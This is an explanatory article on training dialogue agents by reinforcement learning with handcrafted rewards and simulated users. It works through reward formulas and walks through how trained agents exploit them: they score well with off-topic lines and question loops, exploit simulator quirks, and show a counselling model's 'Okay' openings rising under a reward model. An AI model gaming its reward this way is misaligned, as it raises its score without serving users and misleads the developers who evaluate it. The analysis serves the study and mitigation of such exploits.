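# Dialogue agents trained with handcrafted conversational rewards and user simulators

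## Conversation as a reinforcement learning problem

A dialogue agent is a program that converses with a person, by voice or in text. A task-oriented agent helps its user complete a specific task, such as booking a ticket or finding a restaurant. An open-domain agent, or chatbot, has no fixed task. Since the late 1990s, researchers have trained task-oriented agents by reinforcement learning, in which a program tries actions, receives a numerical score for the results and learns to favour the actions that scored well. They began training chatbots the same way in about 2016.

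Training a dialogue agent with reinforcement learning requires a score and a partner to practise with, and neither is easy to get from real conversations. In much of this research, the developers wrote the score themselves as a formula or rule (a handcrafted reward) and built a second program to play the user (a user simulator). The agent trained this way then had to work with people.

### One booking, step by step

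Suppose a user wants two seats for *Casablanca* on Friday. The agent takes four turns to book them. It asks which film, then which day, then how many seats, getting an answer each time, and then makes the booking.

The **state** is the information the agent has recorded at a given moment. After the first answer, it has the film but not the day or the number of seats. Developers call each of these pieces of information a slot. The **action** is what the agent does next. Task-oriented systems usually represent it as a dialogue act, the abstract content of a turn, such as request(date). They represent users' sentences the same way. *Recent Advances and Challenges in Task-oriented Dialog Systems* (Zhang, Takanobu and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of a question about British restaurants in the north of town, which becomes a query with two filled slots, cuisine=British and location=North.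 The **policy** is the rule or network that picks the action given the state. It may select a single action or give each action a probability, written π(a|s).

After each turn the agent receives a **reward**. One typical formula, which Young, Gašić and colleagues (2013), in *POMDP-based Statistical Spoken Dialogue Systems*, describe for a tourist-information system, gives 20 points for a successful dialogue minus the dialogue's length. That amounts to −1 for every turn and +20 at the end if the user got what they came for. The **return** from turn t onwards adds up the rewards still to come:

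G(t) = r(t) + γ·r(t+1) + γ²·r(t+2) + …

The discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less. With γ = 1, the *Casablanca* booking has a return of 20 − 4 = 16. An agent that skips the question about the day and books the wrong evening finishes in three turns with a return of −3. Asking about the day brings an immediate reward of −1, the same as a pointless question would, so the benefit of asking appears only in the return.

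Real systems seldom know the state this well. When Young and colleagues wrote, speech recognisers got 15% to 30% of words wrong in many everyday settings, such as cars and public places, so the better systems kept a belief state, a probability for each thing the user might have meant. Suppose the agent has all the details it needs but is only fairly sure, with probability p, that the user said "Friday". Booking at once has an expected return of 20p − 1. Confirming the day first returns 20 − 2 = 18, assuming one extra turn always settles the matter. Confirming therefore has the higher expected return whenever p is below 0.95. This threshold follows from the rewards the developers chose, 20 for success and −1 for each turn. If they had made success worth 5 points, the threshold would have been 0.8, and the agent would have booked without confirming at lower levels of certainty.

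The two sorts of agent differ most in their actions. Even a moderately sized task-oriented system can have more than ten billion actions if each slot value counts separately, so developers reduce them to a smaller set. Young and colleagues describe policies that choose among 20 to 30 summary actions, such as "confirm the type of food". A hand-written heuristic then fills in the value, and another component turns the result into words. Such a policy can still choose an inappropriate action, such as greeting the user halfway through the conversation or confirming a value it never asked about, but it can't garble a sentence because it doesn't choose the words.

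An open-domain agent has no fixed list of actions to choose from. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning for Dialogue Generation*, Li, Monroe and colleagues (2016) let the action be any utterance, which makes the set of actions infinite. Their state was the previous two turns, and their policy was a neural network that produced a reply word by word. Optimising such a policy can change the language itself, including its grammar, which is partly why they rewarded coherence as well as ease of answering and new information.

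### Why a network trained on recordings answers "I don't know"

Learning over all possible sentences can hardly start from nothing, because random strings of words would almost never earn a useful reward. Researchers therefore began with a supervised model, a network trained to predict the next turn in recorded conversations. The usual design around 2016 was the sequence-to-sequence model. Its first half, the encoder, turns the incoming message into a list of numbers. Its second half, the decoder, assigns a probability to every word in the vocabulary as the first word of the reply, then as the second word given the first, and so on until it produces an end marker. The probability of a whole reply Y to a message X is the product of these steps:

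p(Y|X) = p(y₁|X) · p(y₂|X, y₁) · p(y₃|X, y₁, y₂) · …

Training adjusts the network's weights over millions of recorded pairs so that this product rises for the recorded reply. Li, Galley and colleagues (2015) did this with film subtitles in *A Diversity-Promoting Objective Function for Neural Conversation Models*. The subtitle files don't show who is speaking, so the researchers treated every line as a reply to the line before. This method is crude, but it gave them 20 million pairs.

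The trained network ranked "I don't know" first both when asked "How old are you?" and when asked its name. For the age question, the phrase had an average log-probability of −0.79, compared with −1.64 for "Twenty-five" (closer to zero means likelier). Most people wouldn't answer "I don't know" when asked their name, and the phrase occurred in only 0.45% of the training sentences, although that is a lot for a single phrase.

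*Teaching Machines to Converse* (2020) completes the explanation by pointing out that dull replies are much alike, while specific replies differ from one another. In a hundred recorded answers to the question about age, for example, ten might be "I don't know" and the other ninety might name an age, spread evenly over sixty different ages. A network that matched these proportions perfectly would give "I don't know" a probability of 10% and each age 1.5%. Choosing the most likely reply would therefore produce "I don't know", even though nine people in ten gave their age.

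Researchers have mostly attributed this to the training objective. *Neural Conversation Models and How to Rein Them in* (2023) makes the general argument that an objective that accepts only one true next word can't capture how varied conversation is. The toy count suggests that always picking the single likeliest reply is also partly responsible, since a perfectly trained network would have the same trouble. The same survey also reports considerable work on decoding, the step that picks a reply from the probabilities.

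The remedy that Li and colleagues tried in 2015 worked at that step. They left the training alone and scored each candidate reply T to a message S by

log p(T|S) − λ·log p(T)

where the second term measures how likely the reply is regardless of the message, and λ sets how heavily that counts against it. "I don't know" loses points because it is likely after anything. Unfortunately so is any fluent sentence, and the formula tended to select ungrammatical replies. Li and colleagues had to restrict the penalty to the first few words. There was no reinforcement learning in this step, but it already showed how a sensible-looking formula, once maximised, can return text that its designers did not intend.

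Agents that use a mutual-information score of this kind can still get stuck repeating themselves. In 2016, Li and colleagues had two such agents talk to each other, and in one conversation they kept replying "See you later" to each other. Each reply is fine on its own, so training on one turn at a time cannot penalize the loop, but training on a return summed over the whole conversation can, provided that somebody has written a reward that drops when the agents repeat themselves.

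### Learning from the return

Li and colleagues used a policy gradient method. The agent samples its actions from the policy, plays the dialogue to the end and then adjusts the policy's weights θ for every action it took:

θ ← θ + α·(G − b)·∇log π(a|s)

The update raises the log-probability of each sampled action in proportion to the return minus a baseline b. The step size α is a small constant, and the baseline is an estimate of the usual return, which may come from a second network. If bookings usually return 12, the update raises the log-probabilities of the four acts in the successful booking, which returned 16, with weight 4. It lowers those of the three acts in the failed one, which returned −3, with weight 15. Every act in a dialogue gets the same weight, so the update makes asking for the film less likely after the failed dialogue, even though the question was sensible. This error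 averages out only because the same question also appears in many successful dialogues, which is one reason the method needs so many dialogues.

The rule follows from the gradient of the expected return. The expected return is the sum over actions of π(a)·G(a), and its gradient is the sum of π(a)·G(a)·∇log π(a), an average the agent can estimate by sampling. Subtracting b from G(a) makes the estimate less noisy. It doesn't bias the estimate, because the probabilities always add up to 1 and so the sum of π(a)·∇log π(a) is zero. The calculation doesn't need the derivative of G, so the reward can be any rule a developer writes, and the user can be any program that answers.

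Q-learning, the main alternative, estimates Q(s,a) for each action, which is the return the agent can expect if it takes that action now and acts as well as possible afterwards. The agent then takes the action with the highest estimate, which is easy with thirty dialogue acts but infeasible with every possible sentence. Li and colleagues also avoided Q-learning because a supervised model's weights are a poor starting point for it, since expected returns may differ from the model's log-probabilities by orders of magnitude. A policy gradient can start from those weights, and so from a model that already produces plausible replies.

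### Why developers wrote the reward and simulated the user

No formula measures how good a conversation is, and asking users has its own problems. Young and colleagues found that even yes-or-no answers about whether a dialogue succeeded were unreliable, because many users say yes to be polite and others say no because they expected something the system could never do. Young and colleagues also cite evidence that paid crowd workers rate their dialogues inaccurately. Ratings were also scarce, since each one took a person's time.

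Developers based rewards on what they could compute. For task-oriented agents, this choice had some empirical support. PARADISE, an evaluation framework, predicts users' satisfaction from measurable features of their dialogues, and success and length are usually the most important predictors. This roughly supports the "20 minus length" reward, but only on average, and Zhang and colleagues still judged that manually defined rewards of this sort cannot reliably evaluate a system. Chatbot developers had less to go on because they had no booking to check against a database. Li and colleagues described their own rewards as simple heuristic approximations.

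Researchers used simulators because training required more dialogues than people could easily provide. Young and colleagues estimated that training a realistic spoken system took around 100,000 dialogues. If each took a volunteer three minutes, that would be 5,000 hours of conversation, much of it with an agent that hadn't yet learned to do its job. Some methods needed fewer dialogues, and by 2013 one group had trained a policy directly with people, but this was the exception.

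Recorded conversations looked like a cheaper option, but they show only how users answered what was actually said to them. If the new policy asks something different, the recording doesn't show how the user would have replied. *A survey of statistical user simulation techniques for reinforcement-learning* (Schatzmann, Weilhammer and colleagues, 2006) describes the space of possible dialogues as typically vast. A user simulator always gives a reply, whatever the policy says. For booking tasks, the simulator was often an agenda-based program, which works through a list of things the user still has to say. For chatbots, it could be a second copy of the agent, an arrangement known as self-play.

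### From 1997 to language models

*A Survey on Recent Advances and Challenges in Reinforcement Learning Methods* (Kwan, Wang and colleagues, 2022) credits Esther Levin, Roberto Pieraccini and Wieland Eckert with being the first, in 1997, to treat the choice of the next system action as a Markov decision process. A Markov decision process is the standard mathematical form of a problem with states, actions and rewards, in which what happens next depends only on the present state and action. Levin, Pieraccini and Eckert's fuller account, *A stochastic model of human-machine interaction for learning dialog strategies* (2000), argued that dialogue design is an optimisation problem in which the designer states the objective and an algorithm can search for the strategy.

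Interest in this first version faded when it became clear that ignoring speech recognition errors limited performance. From 2000 researchers turned to partially observable Markov decision processes, the version with belief states, which remained the main approach to statistical spoken dialogue systems for over a decade. After deep networks had learned to play Atari games and Go by reinforcement learning, several groups used them as dialogue policies from 2016, for chatbots as well as for bookings. Today the agent in such experiments is usually a large language model. The simulated user is often one too, either a general model prompted to play a particular user or a model trained further on what real users wrote.

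In 2013 Young and colleagues warned that policy optimisation is extremely good at exploiting inconsistent behaviour in a user simulator. They wrote that an agent trained and tested on the same simulator could easily look excellent and then do poorly with real users. This concern has persisted as the methods have changed. The optimiser can also exploit the handcrafted reward. Evaluations therefore need to test whether a higher reward in simulation means a better conversation with a person, whatever the agent and however the user is simulated.

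## Handcrafted rewards for open-domain conversation

Open-domain conversation has no task outcome to check, such as a completed booking, so a chatbot's developers must decide what makes a reply good and then choose a measure of it that a program can compute. In 2016, Li and colleagues rewarded ease of answering, new information and coherence, with a formula for each. The details of these formulas matter because training raises the scores they produce, including in cases their designers never considered.

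### Three formulas and their weights

Li and colleagues measured ease of answering through its opposite. They listed eight dull responses that sequence-to-sequence models often produce, among them "I don't know what you are talking about" and "I have no idea". For each turn a from the agent, a supervised model then supplied the probability of each dull response s as the answer:

r₁ = −(1/8) · Σ (1/N_s) · log p(s|a)

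N_s is the number of words in s, and dividing by it stops a long phrase from counting as unlikely just because it is long. The model gives each word of a dull response a typical probability of about 0.14 when r₁ is 2 and about 0.02 when r₁ is 4. The formula scores a turn only by the replies it is likely to get. The agent can say "I have no idea" itself, and this lowers r₁ only if it makes a dull reply more likely under the model.

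The term for new information compares two consecutive turns by the same agent. The encoder turns each of them into a vector h, and the reward is

r₂ = −log cos(h_i, h_i+1)

The cosine is 1 when two vectors point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles. An agent that repeats itself word for word gets an r₂ of 0. The reward rises as the turns become less alike, to 0.11 at a cosine of 0.9 and 1.2 at a cosine of 0.3. Li and colleagues describe this as a penalty on similarity, but an agent that repeats itself exactly loses no reward and only misses what it would have earned for a different turn.

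Turns can be hard to answer dully and quite unlike the previous one while making no sense at all. The coherence term is there to prevent this:

r₃ = (1/N_a) · log p(a|c) + (1/N_q) · log p_back(q|a)

Here c is the previous two turns, and q is the second of them, which the agent is replying to. The forward model gives the probability of the reply given the conversation. The backward model, trained on the same sort of data with messages and replies swapped, gives the probability of the message given the reply. "I don't know" gets a high probability from the forward model but makes the message improbable under the backward model, since the question can't be guessed from that answer alone.

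This sum is closely related to the 2015 score for a reply T to a message S. By Bayes' rule, that score equals (1 − λ)·log p(T|S) + λ·log p(S|T), plus a term that doesn't depend on the reply. When λ is one half, the forward and backward directions have equal weight, as in r₃.

The total reward for a turn is

r = 0.25·r₁ + 0.25·r₂ + 0.5·r₃

Coherence gets half the weight, but the weights are a poor guide to how much each term matters, because the terms have different ranges. A log-probability is never above zero, so r₃ can only subtract from the total. r₁ and r₂ are never negative and have no upper limit.

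### Scoring three replies

The following example uses invented numbers to show what this can lead to. The agent says "Bye, see you tonight" and its partner answers "See you at the cinema." The agent then considers three replies.

| Reply (invented) | r₁ | Cosine | r₂ | r₃ | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "See you tonight, bye." | 2.0 | 0.9 | 0.11 | −2.5 | −0.72 |
| "Which film are we seeing?" | 4.0 | 0.3 | 1.20 | −3.6 | −0.50 |
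| "The harbour froze in March." | 4.0 | 0.001 | 6.91 | −6.0 | −0.27 |

The reward is higher for the question than for the farewell, as intended. The farewell is more predictable and has the better r₃, but this is outweighed because the question is easier to answer and less repetitive.

The line about the harbour scores higher than both. Its r₃ is by far the worst of the three and lowers its total by 3 points after weighting, but r₂ adds 1.73. If its cosine had been 0.01, its total would have been −0.85 and it would have come last. No reader could tell a cosine of 0.01 from one of 0.001, since both mean "unrelated", but because r₂ uses a logarithm, the difference changes the total by 0.58 points, more than twice the gap between the farewell and the question. If r₂ were 1 minus the cosine, the harbour line would score −1.75 and the question would win.

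The example doesn't show how often a real agent would find such lines. The harbour line wins only if its cosine is below about 0.0025. Two random directions in a thousand-dimensional space typically have a cosine within about 0.03 of zero, so values this small wouldn't be rare if the vectors were random, but a trained encoder's vectors aren't. A cosine can also be negative, in which case its logarithm is undefined. A working program therefore needs a minimum value for the cosine, which caps r₂ at 6.9 if it is a thousandth and 13.8 if it is a millionth. Li and colleagues don't mention a minimum. They did notice that their agent sometimes drifted to less relevant topics, which they attributed to the trade-off between relevance and repetition in the reward.

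### Training in stages

Training began with supervised learning on about 80 million pairs from film subtitles. Each pair had one line as the target and the two lines before it as the input.

Before putting this network into conversation, Li and colleagues trained it to produce replies with a high mutual-information score, the quantity in r₃. Without this step, it mostly produced dull replies and would have had little variety to learn from. They used the score as a reward because the backward model needs a finished sentence, so the score can't directly guide the choice of each word. The network sampled a set of candidate replies, the forward and backward models scored them, and a policy gradient update, with a baseline from a second network, made the better ones more likely. Early on, supervised training handled the first L words of every reply and reinforcement learning handled the rest.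 Li and colleagues gradually reduced L to zero.

After this stage, two agents talked to each other, taking turns to reply, starting from a message taken from the subtitles. From a pool of 10 million messages, Li and colleagues kept the 0.8 million least likely to get the answer "I don't know what you are talking about", to avoid openings such as "why?" that would have led nowhere. The choice is reasonable, but it means that the agents practised on conversations with good openings, which real users don't always provide.

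The simulation generated five candidate replies at every step. Conversations were two turns long at first and grew to five. Following up every candidate gives 25 possible conversations over two turns and 3,125 over five, so Li and colleagues stopped at five turns.

The agents then learned from the sum of the rewards over the whole conversation:

∇J ≈ Σ_i ∇log p(a_i|c_i) · Σ_j r(a_j)

Every turn gets the same weight, the undiscounted total reward from all turns, including earlier ones. Counting earlier rewards doesn't bias the estimate, because a turn can't affect what came before it, but it adds noise.

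Suppose four turns in a conversation earn −0.50 each and the fifth, the harbour line, earns −0.27, for a total of −2.27. With a baseline of −2.50, the update makes all five turns more likely, with a weight of 0.23. The sensible turns also appear in conversations with ordinary totals, so over many conversations the updates favour lines like the harbour one.

### What the formulas predict

A reward exploit is behaviour that raises the computed reward but lacks the quality the reward's designers wanted. The harbour line is one example, and several others seem possible from the formulas alone.

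The most obvious concerns repetition. Because r₂ compares only consecutive turns, an agent can alternate between "How's work?" and "Any plans for the weekend?" forever and get a good r₂ each time. Li and colleagues observed loops of this kind. A better formula for repetition wouldn't have been enough to prevent them, because the policy's input is only the previous two turns, one of which is the agent's own. By the time the agent asks about work again, its earlier question about work is no longer in the input.

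The list behind r₁ has only eight entries, and many other responses are dull. Li and colleagues acknowledged this but argued that many unlisted dull responses probably lie close to the listed ones in the model's internal representation, so a turn that makes the listed ones unlikely makes the others unlikely too. They did not measure this. It is plausible for near-paraphrases such as "I have no clue", but less so for "Okay" or "See you later", which are just as empty but serve different purposes in a conversation. Even with a complete list, r₁ would measure only how unlikely dull answers are, which doesn't guarantee that a good answer is available. A bizarre or insulting line might score well just because it provokes some other reaction.

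A more general problem is that the scores come from fixed networks. The forward and backward models were trained on film dialogue, so their probabilities should be reasonable for sentences like those in subtitles but may be badly wrong for sentences nobody would write. The policy starts with subtitle-like sentences, but each update favours any sentence that the models happen to score too highly. Because the models never change, the policy can keep exploiting such an error for the rest of training.

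Later systems often limit this drift with a KL penalty for moving the policy π away from the supervised model p₀. The penalty equals the average of log π(a) − log p₀(a) over the policy's own replies. The forward half of r₃ already contains a version of log p₀(a), so it holds the policy near the supervised model to some extent. But it lacks the log π(a) term, and penalizing log π(a) rewards variety. On its own, the forward half of r₃ is highest when the agent always gives the single most likely reply, which is how "I don't know" became a problem in the first place.

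### Five rewards for a friendlier chatbot

Saleh, Jaques and colleagues (2019), in *Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning for Open-Domain Dialog*, chose a different set of properties, drawing on the psychology of listening and on earlier studies of what people like in a chatbot. They computed five rewards:

- **Questions:** the agent earns a reward when its reply contains both a question word and a question mark.
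- **Repetition:** it loses reward for words it has already used in earlier turns, leaving out question words and stop words (very common words such as "the").
- **Similarity:** it earns the cosine between the vectors of its own reply and the simulated user's utterance, which come from a network called the Universal Sentence Encoder.
- **Sentiment:** DeepMoji, a network that detects sentiment by matching text with emojis, scores the reply, and positive emojis earn a reward.
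- **Toxicity:** a classifier trained on 160,000 online comments, with labels for insults, threats, obscenity and the like, estimates the probability that the reply is toxic, and the agent loses that amount.

Two of these rely on trained classifiers, but the reward as a whole is still handcrafted. The developers decided that cheerful emojis should raise it and insults should lower it, without any conversations labelled as good or bad.

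The repetition reward fixes one fault of r₂ by checking earlier turns, so it penalizes an agent that alternates between two questions. But it introduces a smaller fault. "What do you do?" consists entirely of question words and words on a typical stop list, so an agent could ask it every turn without penalty while collecting the question reward. The similarity reward can also be exploited, because the easiest way to match the user's sentence is to repeat it, and the repetition penalty covers only the agent's own earlier words. The question reward proved easy to exploit in practice. An agent that Saleh and colleagues trained on it alone learned to ask a single question over and over.

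Saleh and colleagues trained on all five rewards together. Some of them conflict, so a trick that raises one should lower another. This is sensible, but Li and colleagues' reward also had conflicting terms, and the harbour line won because one term could outgrow the rest. Saleh and colleagues' scores for questions, similarity and toxicity all have fixed limits. According to the appendix of *Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning for Open-Domain Dialog*, they also standardised every reward before combining them, subtracting its mean and dividing by its standard deviation. For example, if an agent asks a question in 20% of its turns, standardising makes a question worth +2 and any other turn −0.5. The rewards then start on a common scale, so each weight roughly reflects how much its reward counts.

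### Rewarding a whole sentence at once

Saleh and colleagues also changed what the reward acts on. Li and colleagues' agent wrote its replies word by word, and each update applied the same weight to every word. Saleh and colleagues' vocabulary had 20,000 words, so choosing word by word would mean 20,000 possible actions at each step, compared with a few tens in an Atari game. Whether a reply repeats something from three turns ago depends on the whole reply, so it is hard to attribute to any one word.

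The agent therefore makes one decision per utterance before it writes any words. An encoder reads the latest utterance. A second network, which updates once per utterance, tracks the conversation and produces the mean and variance of a normal distribution. The agent draws a vector z from this distribution, and a decoder writes the reply word by word, given z. In hierarchical reinforcement learning terms, the network that controls z is the manager and the decoder is the worker.

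Both levels learn from the reward. The training loss for a turn with return R is

L = −(α·R·log p(z|s) + β·R·log π(a|z,s))

where s is the conversation so far, a is the reply, and α and β set how strongly the reward acts on each level. The β part is the familiar update to the words. The α part changes the distribution of z. For one component of z, with mean μ and variance σ², the gradient of log p(z) with respect to μ is (z − μ)/σ². After a good return the mean therefore moves towards the z that the agent drew, and after a bad one it moves away. If nearby values of z produce sentences of similar meaning, the agent can learn that asking about the user's hobby went well, whichever words it happened to use.

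The method allows different rewards at the two levels, such as repetition for the manager and swearing for the worker. For simplicity, Saleh and colleagues used the same rewards for both. They trained the levels jointly because z has many dimensions and they thought a good policy for it would be hard to learn without a signal from the decoder. In simulation, the whole-utterance method beat word-level training on repetition and similarity and matched it on sentiment and toxicity. This fits the reasoning, because a single word can make a sentence rude or cheerful.

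The simulated user was a copy of the agent with fixed weights. Each side took three turns after the opening line, for a total of seven utterances. Saleh and colleagues kept conversations short because longer ones tended to degenerate and go off topic. As a result, the agent received no reward for what happens later in a long conversation.

### A trained judge in place of a formula

Li and colleagues wrote in 2016 that a manually defined reward could not cover everything that matters in a conversation, and that rewards from people would be better. *Teaching Machines to Converse* adds that human rewards are costly and hard to scale, and proposes training a machine to act as the human evaluator.

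*Adversarial Learning for Neural Dialogue Generation* (Li, Monroe and colleagues, 2017) trained a second network, the discriminator, to tell human replies from the agent's. The reward for a reply was the discriminator's estimate of the probability that a person had written it. Unlike the fixed scorer behind r₃, the discriminator kept learning alongside the agent, with five updates for each of the agent's, so a trick that fooled it once would not keep earning high rewards indefinitely.

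Li and colleagues took the opposite approach to Saleh and colleagues in crediting individual words. If the agent answers "I don't know" to a question about its name, the word "I" shouldn't be penalized, since "I am John" starts the same way. To score a partial reply, they had the agent complete it five times and averaged the discriminator's scores. Scoring every word of a 20-word reply this way takes 100 completed samples. They also tried a discriminator that scored partial replies directly, which was much faster but less accurate.

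Training was unstable, and the agent's predictions of real dialogue could become drastically worse within a few hours. Once the discriminator recognised all its replies as machine-generated, the agent received low rewards for every reply and had no example of one that would earn a high reward. Li and colleagues fixed this by regularly giving the agent human replies with a reward of 1, which they noted amounts to alternating with ordinary supervised training.

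Crowd workers preferred the resulting replies in 62% of comparisons with the mutual-information model and preferred that model's replies in 18%. For single replies, the model trained with the 2016 reward had beaten the same kind of baseline by only 40% to 36%. Li and colleagues concluded that the learned reward was more general and more effective, but the figures support this only indirectly because they come from separate experiments on separate samples.

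A discriminator also measures something narrower than quality. People sometimes say "I don't know", so an ideal discriminator would penalise the phrase only to the extent that the agent says it more often than people do in the same situation. Li and colleagues still used handcrafted rules against dull and repetitive replies, but applied them outside the reward. They removed training replies shorter than five words, reduced the learning rate for generic ones and, when the agent composed a reply, penalised words it had already used.

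The approach is still in use, now for simulated users as well. In *Towards User Simulators That Stay On Task And Still Sound Natural* (2026), a simulator is rewarded in part for making a discriminator mistake its messages for those of real users. The paper cites evidence that language models prompted as judges are bad at telling real users' text from AI text, which is a reason to train a discriminator instead.

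### Rewards for conversation in 2025 and 2026

For open-ended conversation, the reward now usually comes from another language model. Baldo, Farinhas and colleagues (2026) write in *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties* that developers mostly use verifiable rewards in mathematics and programming, such as checking the answer or testing the code. Conversation has no equivalent check, so developers use preference reward models or rubrics.

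A preference reward model learns from pairs of replies in which people have marked the one they prefer, so developers no longer need to specify what makes a reply good. The model gives each reply a score r, and training fits these scores so that the probability of people preferring reply A to reply B is σ(r_A − r_B), where σ is the logistic function. If A scores one point higher than B, the model predicts that people will prefer A about 73% of the time. *RRC* (2026) reports training such models for open-ended chat on 40,500 labelled examples.

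*Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes training with a generative reward model, a language model that judges replies. The model compared each of Beam's replies with a fixed reference reply, and Beam's developers periodically recalibrated it against human preferences. They cut every training conversation down to the user's first message, so this part of the training did not involve the long-term return that led Li and colleagues to reinforcement learning. Other developers judge replies within longer conversations. For example, the reward model for spoken dialogue in *Step-Audio-R1.5 Technical Report* (2026) receives the conversation so far and compares the agent's reply with a reference reply, with or without a rubric.

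A rubric is a list of written criteria that a language model checks one by one. In *Evolving Support Priorities in Empathetic Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a trained generator writes a new rubric for every turn of an emotional-support conversation, a judge scores the reply on each criterion, and the reward is a weighted sum of the scores. The calculation resembles that of 2016, but its terms are now written criteria that change with the conversation.

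Some developers still set reward values by hand. *When and What to Ask* (2026) trains a model to ask clarifying questions when a request leaves out something important. Before the final turn, the model gets −2 for answering too early, −0.8 for a question that addresses none of the missing points, 0.8 for a question that addresses at least one, and 1 for a question that addresses them all. A language model decides which case applies. Since no turn can earn more than 1, this reward can't fail in the way r₂ does, but it still depends on the language model judging correctly.

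The newer rewards can also be exploited. Baldo and colleagues trained a language model to write a counsellor's replies, using a reward model fitted to clinical psychologists' preferences. The reward kept rising, but the score on a separate benchmark of mental-health conversations peaked at 3.69 and then fell to 3.39. The share of replies that began with "Okay" grew from almost none to about 60%. An occasional "Okay" is harmless, but a reward model that scores one reply at a time can't detect that most replies start with it. Neither training over several turns with a simulated user nor retraining the reward model on exploits already found prevented exploits of this kind.

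Baldo and colleagues' remedy brings back the list of unwanted behaviours, with a language model as its author. Every five training steps, the model reads 32 recent replies and may add one penalty to the list. A second model checks every reply against the list, and each match costs half a point:

r = r_RM − 0.5 · (number of penalties that apply)

A penalty comes off the list once the sampled replies stop triggering it. The counselling run produced 20 penalties, and the benchmark score late in training was 3.84 instead of 3.39. The benchmark is an automatic proxy for reply quality. Like the eight dull responses of 2016, the list works only on what someone or something has written down. Replies beginning with "Okay" spread just as they had without the method until a penalty that explicitly covered them was added.

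## Task-success rewards and simulated users

A program can check whether a booking agent got its user a ticket for the right film on the right day, so rewards such as "20 minus length" depend mostly on the outcome. This check requires the user's goal, which is available in training because the user simulator selects it. The simulator also replies to the agent and often evaluates the result, so its quirks can affect both the conversation and the score.

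### What a turn costs

*Deep Dyna-Q* (Peng, Xiujun Li and colleagues, 2018) trained film-booking agents on a simulator adapted from the one in *A User Simulator for Task-Completion Dialogues* (Xiujun Li, Lipton and colleagues, 2016). Jiwei Li, who developed the 2016 chatbot rewards, is a different researcher. *Deep Dyna-Q* limited dialogues to L = 40 turns, counting both speakers, and gave the agent 2L = 80 points for success, −L = −40 for failure and −1 for each turn.

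Most of their published average rewards are consistent with a one-point penalty for every agent turn except the last. For example, one agent succeeded in 83.56% of its test dialogues, which averaged 12.77 turns. Under this rule, its average reward would be 0.8356·80 − 0.1644·40 − (12.77/2 − 1) = 54.89, which matches the reported value. The table applies the same rule to four dialogues. Its last column discounts later rewards by γ = 0.95 per agent turn, the value used in training.

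| Dialogue | Turns | Return | Discounted return |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quick success | 12 | 80 − 5 = 75 | 57.4 |
| Slow success | 38 | 80 − 18 = 62 | 19.7 |
| Early failure | 4 | −40 − 1 = −41 | −39.0 |
| Failure at the limit | 40 | −40 − 19 = −59 | −27.5 |

Without discounting, an early failure is better than a late one because it wastes less of the user's time. Discounting reverses this, because the failure penalty of 40 shrinks the later it comes, while the penalties for delay can never total more than 1/(1 − 0.95) = 20. An agent with no chance of success therefore does better to keep talking until the limit than to book the wrong ticket now. This follows from the formula, but Peng and colleagues don't report observing it, and it matters only while the agent has little chance of succeeding.

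The rule for when to confirm "Friday" applies to any extra question. Leaving discounting aside, a question that carries a one-point penalty increases the expected reward if it raises the chance of success by more than 1/(S − F), where S and F are the rewards for success and failure. That threshold was 5 percentage points when the reward was 20 for success minus the dialogue's length, a formula that *User Modeling for Task Oriented Dialogues* (2018) still uses. With rewards of 80 for success and −40 for failure, it is 0.8 points. *End-to-End Optimization of Task-Oriented Dialogue Model with Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2017) gives 15 for success and nothing for failure, so the threshold is 6.7 points. A confirmation that prevents one wrong booking in fifty raises the chance of success by 2 points, so of these three rewards, only 80 and −40 makes it worth asking for.

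Because Peng and colleagues tied both final rewards to L, a longer limit also makes the penalty for each question smaller relative to those rewards. With L = 80, an extra question would raise the expected reward if it increased the chance of success by 0.4 percentage points, regardless of whether real users would have the patience to answer it.

### What counts as success

Li, Lipton and colleagues counted a dialogue as successful if the agent answered all the user's questions and booked tickets that met the user's constraints within the turn limit. They counted every other dialogue as a failure, even when no film in the database fit and the agent correctly said so. They acknowledged that this case could be called a success, but no ticket was booked, and they thought the choice made little difference when comparing algorithms. It makes more difference to what the agent learns, because correctly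 saying that there is no such showing earns the same −40 as making a wrong booking.

*End-to-End Task-Completion Neural Dialogue Systems* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2017) includes two dialogues that illustrate the rule. The simulated user's goal is to book three tickets for *10 Cloverfield Lane* tomorrow and find out the cinema and start time. A rule-based agent books three tickets for the right film and day, but fails because it never gives the cinema or the time. An agent trained by reinforcement learning gives both and succeeds.

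In the successful dialogue, the agent booked an 11:45 a.m. showing at the Regal LA Live without asking which city the user was in. It didn't need to ask, because the goal didn't include a city. When the rule-based agent did ask, the simulated user replied that it didn't care, though most people would. The success test checks only the constraints written in the goal, so it can't penalize an agent for ignoring anything else, such as how far away the cinema is, whether another showing would have suited the user better, or how annoying the conversation was.

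### How an agenda-based simulator works

An agenda-based simulator plays the user by following rules and represents the user by a goal and an agenda. Schatzmann, Thomson and colleagues introduced the method in 2007 in *Agenda-Based User Simulation for Bootstrapping a POMDP Dialogue System*, for developers who had no dialogues to learn from. *Statistical User Simulation with a Hidden Agenda* describes the goal and agenda together as a compact model of the user's state of mind and reports that parameters set by hand were enough to train a competitive policy.

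The film-booking simulator starts each dialogue by drawing a goal at random from a file. Each goal contains constraints, which are values the user already knows, such as the film and the number of tickets. It also contains requests, which are slots the user wants the agent to fill and always include the ticket itself. Li, Lipton and colleagues built the file from 280 conversations that they collected from crowd workers and labelled. For some goals, they took only the slots in the user's first substantive turn, and for others, they combined the slots from all the user's turns.

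The simulator then turns the goal into an agenda, a stack of things the user still has to say or ask. It adds ("pushes") and removes ("pops") items at the top, so the latest addition comes out first. This lets the simulated user respond to the agent's question immediately and then return to the items underneath.

The simulated user speaks first, and rules keep its opening plausible. The opening is usually a question, includes at least one constraint, and names the film if the goal specifies it. After that, the simulator's reply depends on the type of act the agent just produced. If the agent requests a slot, the simulator gives the value in the goal or replies that any value is acceptable. If the agent supplies information, the simulator crosses off the question this answers and moves to the next item.

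Before the user's act reaches the agent, an error model may alter it to imitate mistakes in speech recognition or language understanding. It can delete a slot, replace a value, or replace both the slot and its value. It can also change the type of act, so that a question about the cinema arrives as a question about the film. An agent that reads sentences doesn't need this step, because its own language-understanding component makes enough mistakes. For such an agent, the simulator turns its acts into text with templates, or with a small network if no template fits.

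When the agent announces that the task is complete, the simulator checks that the agenda is empty and that the booking matches the constraints. The dialogue fails if it reaches the turn limit first.

### One dialogue through the agenda

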